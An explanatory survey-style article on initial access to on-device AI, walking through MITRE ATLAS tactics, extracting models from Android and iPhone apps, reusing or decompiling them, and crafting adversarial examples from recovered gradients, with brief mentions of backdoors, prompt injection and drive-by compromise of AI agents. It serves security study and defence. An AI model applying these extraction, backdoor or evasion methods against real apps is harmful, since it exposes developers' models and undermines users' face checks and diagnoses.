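# How attackers gain first access to AI systems on phones, networks and edge devices

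## What does it mean to gain a first foothold in an AI system on a phone, network or edge device?

On-device AI is machine learning that runs on the user's own hardware instead of a provider's server. A phone can separate the speakers in a recording, fill in a damaged part of a photo or answer questions about a text without a network connection, because the trained model (the "on-device model") is stored on the phone. Edge devices work the same way. They process data near its source and include cameras, vehicles, sensors, gateways and small servers.

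*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for on-device AI on phones, links the spread of this technology to the AI chips that phones now contain and to generative models small enough to fit, such as the E2B and E4B versions of Google's Gemma 4. With on-device AI, personal data can stay on the device, answers come faster, and the feature works offline. But people other than the developer also hold the model, the software that runs it and often the hardware.

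An attacker can buy a phone, install an app and copy the AI model out of the app. An attacker can also get into a phone, camera or server that belongs to someone else. These two kinds of attack are easy to confuse, but only the second involves "initial access" in the usual sense, which is the stage when the adversary first gets into the target system. Initial access gives the attacker a foothold, a position inside the system from which they can read data, run code or steer what the system does.

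### The definition in MITRE ATLAS

The definition comes from MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began ATLAS in 2020 and modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Both divide an attack into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The July 2026 version of ATLAS has sixteen tactics. Initial Access is the third, after Reconnaissance (gathering information) and Resource Development (acquiring tools, accounts and material).

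In this tactic, the adversary tries to get into an AI system. MITRE lists networks, mobile devices and edge devices such as sensor platforms as possible targets. The model may run on the device or in the cloud, so the definition covers a phone app that only sends pictures to a server as well as one that does all its work on the phone.

MITRE files seven techniques under Initial Access:

- AI Supply Chain Compromise: the attacker tampers with something the victim will install or load, which may be hardware, AI software, data, a model, a container image (software packed up ready to run) or a tool for an AI agent (a model that can take actions through other programs).
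- Valid Accounts: the attacker gets in with someone else's password or API key, the credential a program uses to call an online service.
- Evade AI Model: the attacker fools a model that guards the entrance, such as a malware detector or a face check.
- Exploit Public-Facing Application: the attacker uses a weakness in a program that anyone on the internet can reach.
- Phishing: the attacker deceives a person by message or call, in some cases with a chatbot or a faked voice or face.
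- Drive-by Compromise: a user, or an AI agent browsing on the user's behalf, opens a web page that contains malicious code or instructions.
- Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application: the attacker leaves instructions in an email, shared document or support ticket for an AI system to take in later.

This list doesn't include prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. MITRE puts it under a later tactic, Execution, though it notes that an injection can be the initial access vector. This classification makes sense if delivery is treated as a separate step. A web page or an email brings the text into the system, and the injection happens when the model acts on it. MITRE treats malicious model files the same way, counting their arrival as a supply chain compromise and loading one as Execution.

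The catalogue fits phones less well than its definition suggests. MITRE labels every technique with the platforms it applies to, and the labels on these seven are either "Enterprise" or a type of AI (predictive, generative, agentic). Initial Access has no entry for a malicious app on the same phone as the AI app, or for a thief who opens up the device. The same emphasis on organisations appears in MITRE's (2026) initial scenarios for rehearsing attacks on AI systems, which included prompt injection against companies' chatbots. For phones, the gap has to be filled from ATT&CK, which has a separate mobile section. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record that the October release brought back a mobile technique called "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means", absent since version 11, which covers apps that reach a phone from outside an official store.

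*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This taxonomy is useful for working out what an attacker wants from a model, but ATLAS is the better guide to how the attacker got in because it is ordered by the steps of an intrusion.

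### Access to the model as a separate tactic

ATLAS has another tactic with a similar name, AI Model Access, which comes fourth, directly after Initial Access. It concerns access to the model rather than to the system around it. MITRE describes levels of access ranging from full knowledge of the model's internals to access only to the place where its data are collected.

Four techniques range from direct to indirect access. With Full AI Model Access, the attacker knows the model's structure, its weights (the numbers set during training) and the list of answers it can give. Attacks that use this knowledge are white-box attacks. With AI Model Inference API Access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Attacks made this way are black-box attacks. Access is even less direct with AI-Enabled Product or Service, where the attacker uses a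 product that contains a model and gathers what information they can from its logs or results. Physical Environment Access requires no contact with the software, because the attacker changes what the sensor records, for example by altering an object in front of a camera.

An attacker can get the model out of a phone app before breaking into any system. The order of the ATLAS tactics suggests the reverse, and attacks on a model in a company's data centre often do happen that way. For a phone app, the attacker searches an app store for apps with AI features, which ATLAS counts as Reconnaissance, then downloads one and extracts the model. This second step fits Acquire Public AI Artifacts, an entry under Resource Development that lists .tflite, a common format for models on Android, among the file types to look for. The attacker then has Full AI Model Access without having used Initial Access,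 and can learn everything about the model before making any contact with the people who use it.

A copied model can put people other than its owner at risk. MITRE notes that an adversary with a copy can test an attack once, offline and unobserved, and then use it against many edge devices that run the same model. Copying the model doesn't give the adversary a foothold on any of those devices, because the attack still has to reach them some other way.

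### One photograph, four layers

Huang and colleagues divide on-device inference, or getting an answer from a trained model on the device itself, into four layers. Their example is a skin cancer app that takes a user's photo of a mole and returns a melanoma prediction with a referral to a dermatologist.

The photograph enters through the input layer. The app gets it from the camera through an operating system interface, resizes it, rescales the colour values and converts the result into a tensor, an array of numbers in the shape the model expects. An attacker can target the picture or the code that prepares it. A doctored picture can be an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. Attacking the code takes more work. Huang and colleagues describe a method that altered the resizing, rotation and colour steps in real Android apps without changing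 the models. It relied on repackaging, which means taking an app apart, changing it and rebuilding it for redistribution, so the victim would have to install the altered version. A wrong diagnosis from a doctored picture is harmful, but it gives the attacker no presence on the phone. A flaw in the software that decodes pictures is more serious because it can let the attacker run their own code.

Next the app needs its model file, which holds the model's structure and weights, a specification of its inputs and outputs, and extras such as the names of the skin conditions. Common formats are .tflite and Core ML's .mlmodel on phones, and GGUF for language models that people run on their own computers. Anyone who can read the file can attempt model extraction, which is recovering a model's structure, weights or usable function without permission. Anyone who can write to it can swap in another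 model or add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular mark in the picture. Attackers can do both on their own phones with enough effort, but on a stranger's phone they must first get access to the file or persuade the stranger to download a malicious one.

Software called the runtime then loads the model file and carries out its computation. Examples are LiteRT on phones and llama.cpp for language models on home computers. The runtime sets aside memory, goes through the model's operations in order and sends each to the main processor, the graphics chip or an accelerator (a chip or part of a chip built for neural-network arithmetic). It needs the plain weights to calculate with, so encryption of the model file usually ends at this point, and a person who controls the device can look for the weights in memory. Attackers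 can also get in through the runtime itself, because it has to interpret a complicated file, and a mistake in its file-reading code may let a malicious file take over the app that opened it.

The next layer down is the hardware. The calculation may run in the phone's normal environment, in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or partly in each, so that only some parts of the model are protected. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area meant to stay private even if the main operating system is compromised. Attackers at this layer use side channels, which leak information through timing, power use, radiation or shared memory rather than the intended output. Huang and colleagues cite one attack that used a power monitor to infer a model's structure and another that used traces in the processor's cache. Accelerators are another way in, because apps reach them through drivers in the operating system,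 and a flaw in a driver can give an attacker in one app control of the whole phone.

The same model therefore exists during one diagnosis as a file, as plain weights in memory, and as data passed to a chip, and encrypting the file does not protect the other two forms.

### The same app with a cloud model

If the developer keeps the model on a server, the phone still takes the picture, sends a request and displays the reply. The model file, the runtime, the intermediate results and the chips that run the model all stay with the provider.

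A person who installs this version receives the code that makes the request, but not the model. To copy the model, they would have to send in many pictures, record the answers and train an imitation on them. According to MITRE, black-box attacks are generally less effective than white-box attacks and need more queries. The provider may also be monitoring those queries. An attacker with the on-device version can run the model unobserved, as often as the phone's battery allows.

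The cloud version chiefly protects the developer's model, and it does so by sending the patient's photograph of the mole to a place the patient cannot check. A single intrusion at the provider could expose every user's pictures, while a break-in on one phone exposes only one person's. An attacker can also use a stolen API key from anywhere in the world.

### Where the attacker stands

Huang and colleagues sort adversaries by whether they manipulate the input, the model, or the execution. The attacker's position relative to the victim's device is more helpful for judging how serious an attack is. Four positions matter here.

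An attacker who owns a device that holds the model does not need to break in. Installing the skin app delivers the model, either inside the app or as a download when it starts, and owning the hardware gives, in MITRE's words, "complete control of the environment". The owner can search the app's files, run it under a monitoring tool and repeat the experiment for months. Huang and colleagues point out that developers can still make a complete, reusable copy hard to get by using their own encryption or an unusual runtime. These obstacles are technical, and the attacker can work on them on their own device, but owning that device gives no access to anyone else's phone.

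A remote attacker starts with only a way to send content to the device, such as a message, web page, document, picture or downloadable model file. What the attacker can achieve depends on what the device does with that content. Some attacks need the victim to open or install something, but a zero-click attack needs no action because the device processes the content as it arrives. Attackers can also look for local model servers, which are programs such as Ollama or llama-server that answer requests to a model running on the user's own machine. If such a server accepts requests from the internet, a stranger can send prompts directly to the model.

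A malicious app on the same device, usually one the user installed, has a foothold on the phone but not yet in the skin app, because phone operating systems keep each app's files away from other apps. The two apps still share the processor's caches, the accelerator and its driver. To reach the skin app, the malicious app has to exploit a flaw or leak in something they share, or use permissions the user has granted it, such as reading the screen.

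An attacker with physical possession of a device may be a thief, a repairer, or a passer-by who unscrews a camera from a wall. Possession lets the attacker open the case, connect to test points on the circuit board, and use instruments to measure power use or electromagnetic radiation while the model runs. Owners can do all of this to their own phones, but a thief faces a locked screen that the owner can unlock, and may want the victim's data more than the developer's model.

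Research papers do not always keep these positions apart. Huang and colleagues open their survey with an attacker who extracts the model from a traffic-sign app, adds a backdoor, reassembles the app and then triggers the backdoor with marks on real signs. The attacker can do everything up to the reassembly on their own phone. Other road users are in danger only once they run the altered copy, and the example does not explain how it would reach them. The survey is more careful later on, where it describes attacks on the model file as often practical, because they can start from an installation the attacker controls, and treats reading the memory of another user's running app as a much stronger assumption.

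### What sets on-device deployment apart

Five properties distinguish these systems from models on a server, and each of them opens some of the routes above.

The developer ships a copy of the model to every user, including attackers, and cannot recall the copies or see what users do with them.

Many apps share base models because developers often adapt a public pretrained model to their own task. An attacker who identifies the public model can practise on a model that closely resembles the app's, sometimes without extracting anything from the app.

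When developers copy a runtime into their app, fixes can arrive late because the developer must rebuild the app and the user must update it before a fix reaches the phone. If the runtime is part of the operating system, as Core ML is on iPhones, the vendor can fix it for all apps at once.

Inputs come from the outside world, but how much outsiders can influence them depends on the application. A camera that reads traffic signs processes whatever people put beside the road. The skin app processes pictures its user chose to take. For such apps, Huang and colleagues consider it a strong and less practical assumption that an attacker can control another person's inputs.

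Finally, attackers can get physical access to the hardware and probe it. A provider can restrict entry to a data centre, but people leave phones in taxis, and roadside cameras are unattended overnight.

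## How is a model taken out of a mobile app?

Researchers have used two main methods to take models out of ordinary copies of phone apps. In static analysis, they search the app's files without running it, which is enough if the developer shipped the model unencrypted. In dynamic analysis, they run the app on a phone they control and copy the model from memory after the app decrypts it.

Both methods have worked on commercial apps. Their success rates are easy to misread because the large surveys cover apps from 2023 or earlier, and some percentages are shares of apps, some of models, and some of only those apps whose AI feature the researchers managed to start.

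### Finding the file in the package

An Android app is a compressed package of program code, libraries compiled for the phone's processor, and resources such as pictures and sounds. Free tools can unpack it, and if the developer put the model in the package, the model will be among the extracted files. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), most on-device models are in one of two standard resource folders, and a researcher can confirm that a file is a model by trying to load it.

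Many model files have a recognizable ending, such as .tflite for LiteRT or .pb for TensorFlow, Google's general machine-learning framework, but developers can name files as they like. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) checked a sample of apps by hand and found 24 that followed no clear naming convention, some using endings as vague as .bin or .dat. Their search tool, ModelXRay, therefore combined several clues. It searched the app's libraries for traces of machine-learning frameworks, including the names of network types such as "CNN" and "LSTM", and looked for folder names such as "models". It then discarded files that were too small or had an unlikely ending such as .jpg.

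To tell encrypted models from plain ones, ModelXRay measured each file's entropy, which is how evenly the possible byte values occur in it. If value i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the file, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is highest, at 8 bits per byte, when all 256 possible values are equally common. Good encryption makes a file look random, so the entropy of encrypted models is very close to 8. Unencrypted models typically had an entropy between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 7.99 and checked file types to rule out compressed files, which also have high entropy.

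Researchers scanned 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant, and found on-device models in 1,468 of them. In 602 of those apps (41%), the models were not encrypted, so anyone could take them by downloading and unpacking the app.

The 41% mostly reflects one store, because 1,131 of the 1,468 apps came from 360 Mobile Assistant. In that store, 66% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with only 26% on Google Play. Protection also looks rarer when models are counted instead of apps, since 4,254 of the 6,522 models (65%) were unencrypted, although the paper gives this share as 77%.

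Commercial vendors encrypted their models more often than the average developer did. SenseTime, a Chinese company, sells face-recognition models that other developers build into their apps. More than 79% of the apps using its framework had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of those using TensorFlow. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the difference to ready-made encryption features that only some frameworks offer.

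### Reading a decrypted model from memory

Encrypting the file stops anyone who only unpacks the app, but the runtime needs the unencrypted weights. Cryptographic methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, judge them far too slow for real apps. In practice, the app decrypts the file into a block of memory and passes that block to the runtime. A person who owns the phone can insert monitoring code into the running app and copy the block.

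Sun and colleagues built a second tool, ModelXtractor, to test this. By default it copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them, because decryption had finished by then. If that failed, the researchers had four other strategies, including copying the app's whole working memory while the AI feature was running. They recognised models by the layer names and format markers in the data. If they didn't know the format, they looked for a block the same size as the encrypted file.

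The default strategy was enough for 12 of the 15 models the paper lists individually, so most of these apps left the decrypted model in memory until the end. Extra layers of encryption made little difference. One loan app encrypted each model, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but Sun and colleagues still found the plain models in memory. The developer of a malware detector left the model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand app features it takes as input, hoping the model would be useless without the list. The researchers captured the list as the app decrypted it.

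Sun and colleagues tried 82 apps, got the AI feature running in 29 and recovered models from 18. They report a 66% success rate, but 18 out of 29 is 62%, and 18 out of 82 is 22%. They chose the 59 Chinese apps in the sample for variety and for the popularity of their models, so these percentages are not fair estimates for apps in general.

Many of the failures were unrelated to encryption. Some apps required a phone number from a particular region, and banking and loan apps required a local bank account before starting the face check. A local customer with an account would not face that obstacle. But in 11 apps the feature ran and the tool still missed the model, so some failures were technical.

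Apps share models, so an attacker can also take a model from whichever app is easiest to attack. The protected models that Sun and colleagues recovered appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of the apps with protected models. The most widely shared encrypted model in their collection, found in 81 apps, was a SenseTime model for liveness detection, which checks that a live person and not a photograph is in front of the camera.

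Some thieves may be able to copy a licence instead of decrypting the model. Commercial vendors' software often checks a licence before it unlocks the model, but Sun and colleagues found that developers usually shipped the licence file unprotected in the app. They counted 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence, including one licence that 12 companies shared. They consider this a sign of illegal use, which is plausible given that Face++, another face-recognition vendor, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence. When the researchers warned 12 major vendors about leaking models, five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect the models.

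### Later counts of Android models

Nayan and colleagues repeated the static search on a larger scale. They used ModelXRay to look for models in about 210,000 Android apps from the research archive AndroZoo, all dating from 2020 or later. They found about 16,500 model files, of which only about 3,000 were distinct. They could read 48.81% of all the files, and 33.83% of the distinct models, straight from the package.

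These are shares of models, so they can't be compared directly with the 41% of apps in the earlier study. The gap between the two figures implies that each readable model appeared about eight times in the collection on average, against a little over four times for the rest. Developers seem to copy unprotected models more, as one would expect if many are free models that nobody is trying to keep secret. A readable file is therefore not always a loss to someone. But Nayan and colleagues found that the readable share rose between 2020 and 2023, despite the earlier warnings.

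A later review, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), takes its main figures from the study by Nayan and colleagues, but says they extracted 16,500 models. They actually found 16,500 models, and only about half of those could be extracted directly.

Nayan and colleagues tried to repeat the memory attack on ten models and did not recover a complete copy of any. They picked the ten at random from the 27 models, out of 3,000 distinct ones, that were both encrypted and in one of the two families of file format that ModelXtractor supports. Some apps resisted the monitoring code, some never started the AI feature, and others required foreign phone numbers or bank accounts. ModelXtractor also could not reliably identify where a model began and ended in memory.

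All ten attempts failed, but this is weak evidence that encryption works, because in several of these apps the model may never have been decrypted while the researchers were watching. The attempts do show that memory extraction is slow manual work and that the tools quickly go out of date as formats change. Nayan and colleagues conclude that it can't be done on a large scale and takes some luck. They think another tool, AdvDroid, could help with starting the AI feature, because it traces which actions on the screen lead to the model, but its code was not public, so they could not test it.

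### Using a model without taking it out

An attacker who can run a model on demand may not need its weights. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) built a tool that leaves the model in the app and makes the app run it. The app already contains code that loads the model, passes any licence check, decrypts the weights and prepares the input, so an attacker who can call that code with their own pictures gets the model's answers without understanding any of these steps.

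DeMistify starts from the compiled libraries that run the model and works backwards through the app's code to the outermost functions that control them. In one finance app's login feature, one of these functions sets up the face checker and the other accepts a picture and returns a result. The tool works out the order of these calls and the values the app passes in, then writes a script that makes the same calls with a picture the attacker chooses. The script runs inside the real app on the attacker's phone.

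Ren and colleagues began with 427,471 free apps that were popular on Google Play in September 2021. Automatic filters picked out 2,207 with on-device AI. One person then installed and ran each of these and dropped the ones that crashed, had garbled code or offered no recognisable AI service, which left 1,511. DeMistify got correct results from 1,250 of them, or 83%. The success rate differed with the way the app stored its models:

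| Storage of the models | Apps tested | Apps reused |
|---|---|---|
| Readable in a standard format | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Custom format that common tools can't read | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |

Custom formats gave no protection against this attack. The tool's success rate was higher for them, possibly because many of these apps use commercial software kits, which tend to present the same functions in every app that includes them, but Ren and colleagues do not test that explanation. The success rate was lower for apps that used encryption, though there were only 85 of them. Developers commonly obfuscate their code by replacing meaningful names with short random ones, but this did not help much. The tool succeeded on 88% of the 821 apps that did this and on 76% of the others.

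This is closer to stealing a service than stealing a model, because the attacker has to keep the app running somewhere and still lacks the weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that a thief could run the app in the cloud and offer its AI feature to others for free, at the developer's expense. The attacker can also ask the model an unlimited number of questions. About 90% of the reusable apps returned detailed numbers, such as the coordinates of a face or the probability that it is smiling, and an attacker can use these outputs to train an imitation of the model.

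### iPhone apps

Researchers know less about iPhones, partly because app files are harder to collect there. For *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) gathered 2,907 iPhone apps by September 2022 and found 1,883 working models in 334 of them. That share overstates how common such apps were, because the researchers had searched for apps likely to contain models. Among the 2,312 top-rated free apps in the collection, 190 (about 8%) had models.

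Of the 1,744 models whose framework the researchers could confirm, 638 used Apple's Core ML, the most common framework. Hu and colleagues call Core ML models "gray-box" because outsiders can study their structure but have great difficulty extracting the weights. Another 400 were in the TensorFlow Lite format (now called LiteRT), which is as readable on an iPhone as on an Android phone.

Many developers publish the same app for iPhone and Android, and an attacker can sometimes get the iPhone app's model from the Android version. Hu and colleagues compared each iPhone app with its Android counterpart. They couldn't read the Core ML weights, so they either converted the Android model to Core ML and compared the two, or gave both models the same inputs and checked that the outputs were identical. In 62 cases, a Core ML model on the iPhone matched a TensorFlow Lite model on Android, so anyone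 could get the weights from the Android package.

That is only about a tenth of the Core ML models, so the shortcut does not work for most of them. Of the 334 Android counterpart apps, 125 used completely different models and 68 had none on the device. In a smaller sample that the researchers checked by hand, the Android developers had obfuscated or encrypted the counterparts of 24 of 226 iPhone models. The iPhone versions of those 24 may be easier to study.

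### Models compiled into program code

Some apps contain no recognisable model file because the developer has used a deep-learning compiler, which translates a trained model into machine code for a particular processor, mainly to make it run faster. ModelXRay looks for model files, so surveys that use it can miss compiled models.

Compiling a model does not always hide it. *Learning to Reverse DNNs from AI Programs Automatically* (2022) describes how TVM, a widely used compiler, produces three files: one for the graph (the plan of which operation feeds which), one for the weights and one for the machine code. An attacker has a harder task when there is only a single executable, because they have to work out all three from it.

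Attackers can recover a model from compiled code because neural networks use a small set of standard operations. A convolution, for example, slides a small grid of weights across an image, and its machine code has a recognisable pattern of loops and multiplications. BTD, the tool in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022), uses a trained classifier to label each function with the operation it performs. It then runs the program and follows the data from one function to the next to find the order of the operations. It worked on the output of three compilers, from Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, but only for the x86 processors found in most desktop computers and servers, while phones mostly use Arm processors.

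REDLC (Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar approach on TVM executables. According to Huang and colleagues, it recovers the graph, infers the type and settings of each operation from the machine code, and rebuilds a model that the attacker can train further, unlike an ordinary on-device model, which can only give answers. *NeuroDeX* (2025) extends this recovery to different processor types and to quantised models, whose developers have rounded the weights to small whole numbers to save space. Compiling a model for speed is therefore weak protection against a skilled attacker, though recovering a compiled model takes much more expertise than unpacking an app.

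### Why many attempts still fail

Huang and colleagues name custom encryption and unusual runtimes as obstacles to extraction. Both are effective because an extraction tool detects only what it was built to recognize. It may watch the common decryption functions or search memory for the markers of common model formats. If a developer has written their own decryption functions and format, the tool finds nothing, even though the unencrypted weights are somewhere in memory.

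*THEMIS* (2025) reports two problems with an existing extraction method when it was tried on several real apps with encrypted models. Some apps used decryption functions that the method did not recognise, so it copied memory blocks that the model had never been written to. A complete list of these functions isn't feasible, because any developer can write a new one. Other extracted models lacked a description of their inputs and outputs. A model that expects colour values between −1 and 1 gives nonsense if it receives values between 0 and 255, and a list of 40 output numbers means little without the 40 labels.

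THEMIS, a tool that marks a model so that its owner can later prove theft, must first extract the model from the app. Huang and colleagues report that it succeeded with 327 of 403 AI apps from Google Play, or 81%. The failures came from unknown decryption functions and from apps that resist repackaging. Extraction alone could have worked on more than 327 apps, since a model may still be extractable from an app that resists repackaging.

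Custom protection works well against attackers who collect thousands of models automatically, but less well against someone who has weeks to spend on a particular model. It also protects a model's weights better than its functionality, as DeMistify's results with custom formats show.

### When the model is a language model

The apps in these surveys mostly contained small models for images. The models that Hu and colleagues found on iPhones averaged 0.45 megabytes. A language model with one billion weights is roughly a thousand times larger, at about 500 megabytes, even if each weight is stored in only four bits. Developers therefore have a strong reason to leave the model out of the package and have the app download it later. Sun and colleagues had already found 109 apps that contained machine-learning libraries but no model, and concluded that these must download theirs after installation.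 As this becomes common, surveys that only unpack apps will miss more models, although the phone's owner can still look for the file after it downloads.

Some apps may not contain a model. *Less Is More* (2026), a case study of adding a small language model to an Android word game, mentions LiteRT-LM, MLC LLM and Android's AICore as software for running such models on phones. AICore is a system service that lets apps use a language model already on the phone, so unpacking an app that relies on it yields the developer's code and instructions but not the model's weights.

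There is also less to steal. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, and companies publish the weights of many models small enough for a phone. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2B among others. If an app uses one of these unchanged, a thief does a lot of work to extract a file that anyone can download.

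Only the developer's additions remain secret. The developer may have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on their own data and slightly changing the public weights. They may instead have added an adapter, a much smaller set of extra weights that the runtime applies on top of the unchanged base model. Or they may have just written a prompt, the instructions that the app puts in front of the user's text. An attacker can search for an adapter file in the same way as any other model file. A prompt is even harder to hide, because the app has to pass it to the runtime as ordinary text, which a person who controls the phone can read.

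A public base model can also help an attacker recover the private weights of a model fine-tuned from it. Some protection schemes keep part of a language model's computation inside a trusted execution environment and send the rest to the faster graphics chip, with the weights disguised. Huang and colleagues describe ArrowMatch, an attack by Wang and colleagues that undoes a lightweight version of this disguise. It compares the directions of the disguised weight vectors with those of the public base model, so it would not work if the base model were secret. Fine-tuning usually turns each vector only a little, so a disguised vector still points almost the same way as the public one it came from. The attacker can therefore match the two and then recover the private values.

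Research on apps that contain language models is at an early stage. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) examines how Android developers add language models to their apps, either on the phone or through a provider's online service, and focuses on integration and maintenance. Huang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that security research on mobile AI still dealt mainly with image models. The extraction rates from 2020 to 2024 can't be assumed to apply to language models, because they describe small, self-contained files, many of which held everything the developer wanted to protect.

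## What can someone with a copy of the model do to other people's devices?

An attacker with a copy of a model can prepare inputs that make the same model give wrong answers on someone else's device, or can alter the model or the code around it and try to get the altered version onto that device. Researchers have made both methods work against many real apps on their own phones and computers, but they have shown much less about how the attack would reach a victim.

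A wrong answer gives the attacker access only if the model controls access, as a face check does. Such models are fairly common in apps. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 245 distinct models and judged that 20 to 30% of them did security-critical work. The collection included 23 models for recognising faces, 14 for reading identity cards and two for detecting malware.

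### How gradients help an attacker

An image classifier turns a picture into a score for each possible answer. To lower one of these scores, an attacker needs to know which pixels to change and in which direction. The gradient provides this by listing, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score changes as that value rises.

The simplest case is a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ, because the gradient is then just the list of weights. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most 2/255, or two brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which a person would hardly notice. They lower the values that have positive weights and raise those that have negative weights, so that every change pushes the score down. If the average size of a weight is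 0.001, the score falls by

(2/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 1.18.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and uses the standard logistic function to turn scores into probabilities. If the score falls from 0.50 to −0.68, the probability falls from 62% to 34%, and the model switches to the other answer.

Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect because most of them would cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.001, the typical shift would be (2/255) × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.003, which is 388 times smaller than if every change pushed the output in the same direction.

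Real networks are not weighted sums, so a gradient is accurate only near the picture it was calculated for. Attack methods such as projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one. If the total change exceeds a set limit, they pull the picture back within it.

Training software calculates gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from output to input. A phone only has to run the network forwards, so LiteRT has no function that returns gradients. Quantised models add a second obstacle because they round values. A small change before a rounding step usually leaves the rounded result the same, so the gradient of that step is zero almost everywhere. The attacker still has the weights in the file, but no ready way to calculate gradients from them.

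Attackers can also generate adversarial examples without gradients by running the model many times and observing how its answers change, but this takes longer and works less often. Deng and colleagues needed an average of 62 minutes per model this way, compared with under three minutes with gradients. They defeated 13 of the 41 models that they could only query through the app, and 103 of the other 204.

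### Getting the gradients back

An attacker can use any model that supports backpropagation and calculates nearly the same answers as the one on the phone, so they don't need the original weights. In 2022, Deng and colleagues still described it as impossible to turn a TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT) model back into its trainable original, because rounding destroys information.

In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) built a tool called REOM that produces such a model. They searched 173,905 Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022 and extracted 244 TensorFlow Lite models. Existing software could convert only 16 of them into working models for PyTorch, a framework researchers use for training.

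REOM first converts the phone model to ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, and then makes three kinds of repair. It turns each rounded weight back into an ordinary decimal number by subtracting one constant stored beside it (the "zero point") and multiplying by another (the "scale"). It replaces phone-specific operations with combinations of basic ones. For example, a step that rescales and rounds a number becomes a division, an addition and a limit on the range, without the rounding that blocked the gradient. For operations it doesn't recognise, it looks for a standard operation with a similar name and checks on 100 random inputs that the two give nearly the same results.

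This worked for 226 of the 244 models, or 92.6%. All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations. In a separate test on nine image classifiers, the converted model's accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the phone model's.

Zhou and colleagues then used the converted models to craft adversarial examples and tried these on the phone models. For comparison, they repeated the attack in the way earlier researchers had done it, with a similar public model in place of the converted one. They summarise the gain as a rise in success from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller. Both figures come from one of the nine classifiers, a general object recogniser. The results for the skin cancer classifier are quite different at small sizes:

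| Size of the change | Objects, converted model | Objects, similar model | Skin cancer, converted model | Skin cancer, similar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.03% | 4.56% | 1.91% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 96.14% | 5.62% | 20.58% | 0.31% |
| 1.0 | 99.65% | 10.23% | 100% | 3.02% |

At the largest change size, attacks using the converted models succeeded more than 96% of the time against each of the nine classifiers, while attacks using similar models never exceeded 42%. The advantage of having gradients is large and consistent. But the smallest change that works depends heavily on the model, and an 89% success rate is not typical for changes as small as 0.01.

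To fool an app, an attacker also has to prepare pictures the way the app does. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) shows an object detector that works when its input is resized to 300 by 300 pixels but goes wrong at 256 by 256. The paper's tool, ASTM, starts from the line of code that runs the model, then traces backwards to find everything that affects the input and forwards to find everything that uses the output. It rewrites this code to run on a desktop computer and rebuilds the model with backpropagation. *TIM* (2024), which appears to be the published version of the same work, likewise reports converting 100 commercial models.

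Wu and colleagues attacked their 100 rebuilt models with PGD and found weaknesses in 56, or in 78 when they doubled the permitted change to the input. They counted a classifier as weak if the attack changed its answer on at least 60% of the test pictures. But 54 of the models changed the style of photos, mostly for editing and beautification, and another eight sharpened pictures. These 62 counted as weak if the attack spoiled the resulting picture, which is seldom a security problem.

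### Attacking through a shared base model

An attacker may not need to convert the phone model if its developer built it from a public one. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), an early study of adversarial attacks on models in real apps, identified the public model behind each phone model and used it to craft adversarial examples. These often worked poorly against the phone models, because a public model that recognises everyday objects is only loosely related to one that recognises flowers or banknotes.

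Huang and Chen improved on this in *Smart App Attack* (2022) by copying the developer's work more closely. They compare the phone model with each public model by counting the layers they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. If the two are at least 80% similar, they treat the public model as the base. They then look for the longest run of layers with identical weights, which shows how much of the base the developer left unchanged.

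With this information, the attacker can retrain the same base in the same way, but for a simpler task with only two answers. For a skin cancer app, Huang and Chen trained a model to distinguish melanoma from nevus, the harmless kind of mole that the app most often confused with melanoma. They found the app's category names in a label file inside the app and collected pictures through a public dataset search. Because they trained this model themselves, they had its gradients, and the pictures that fooled it often fooled the app too.

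Researchers searched 63,112 Google Play apps and found 394 with TensorFlow Lite models. They excluded 280 that contained only Google's standard detectors for faces, barcodes and text. Of the remaining 114 apps, 53 used a model adapted from a public one. The attack succeeded on 38 of those 53 (72%), or about a tenth of the original 394.

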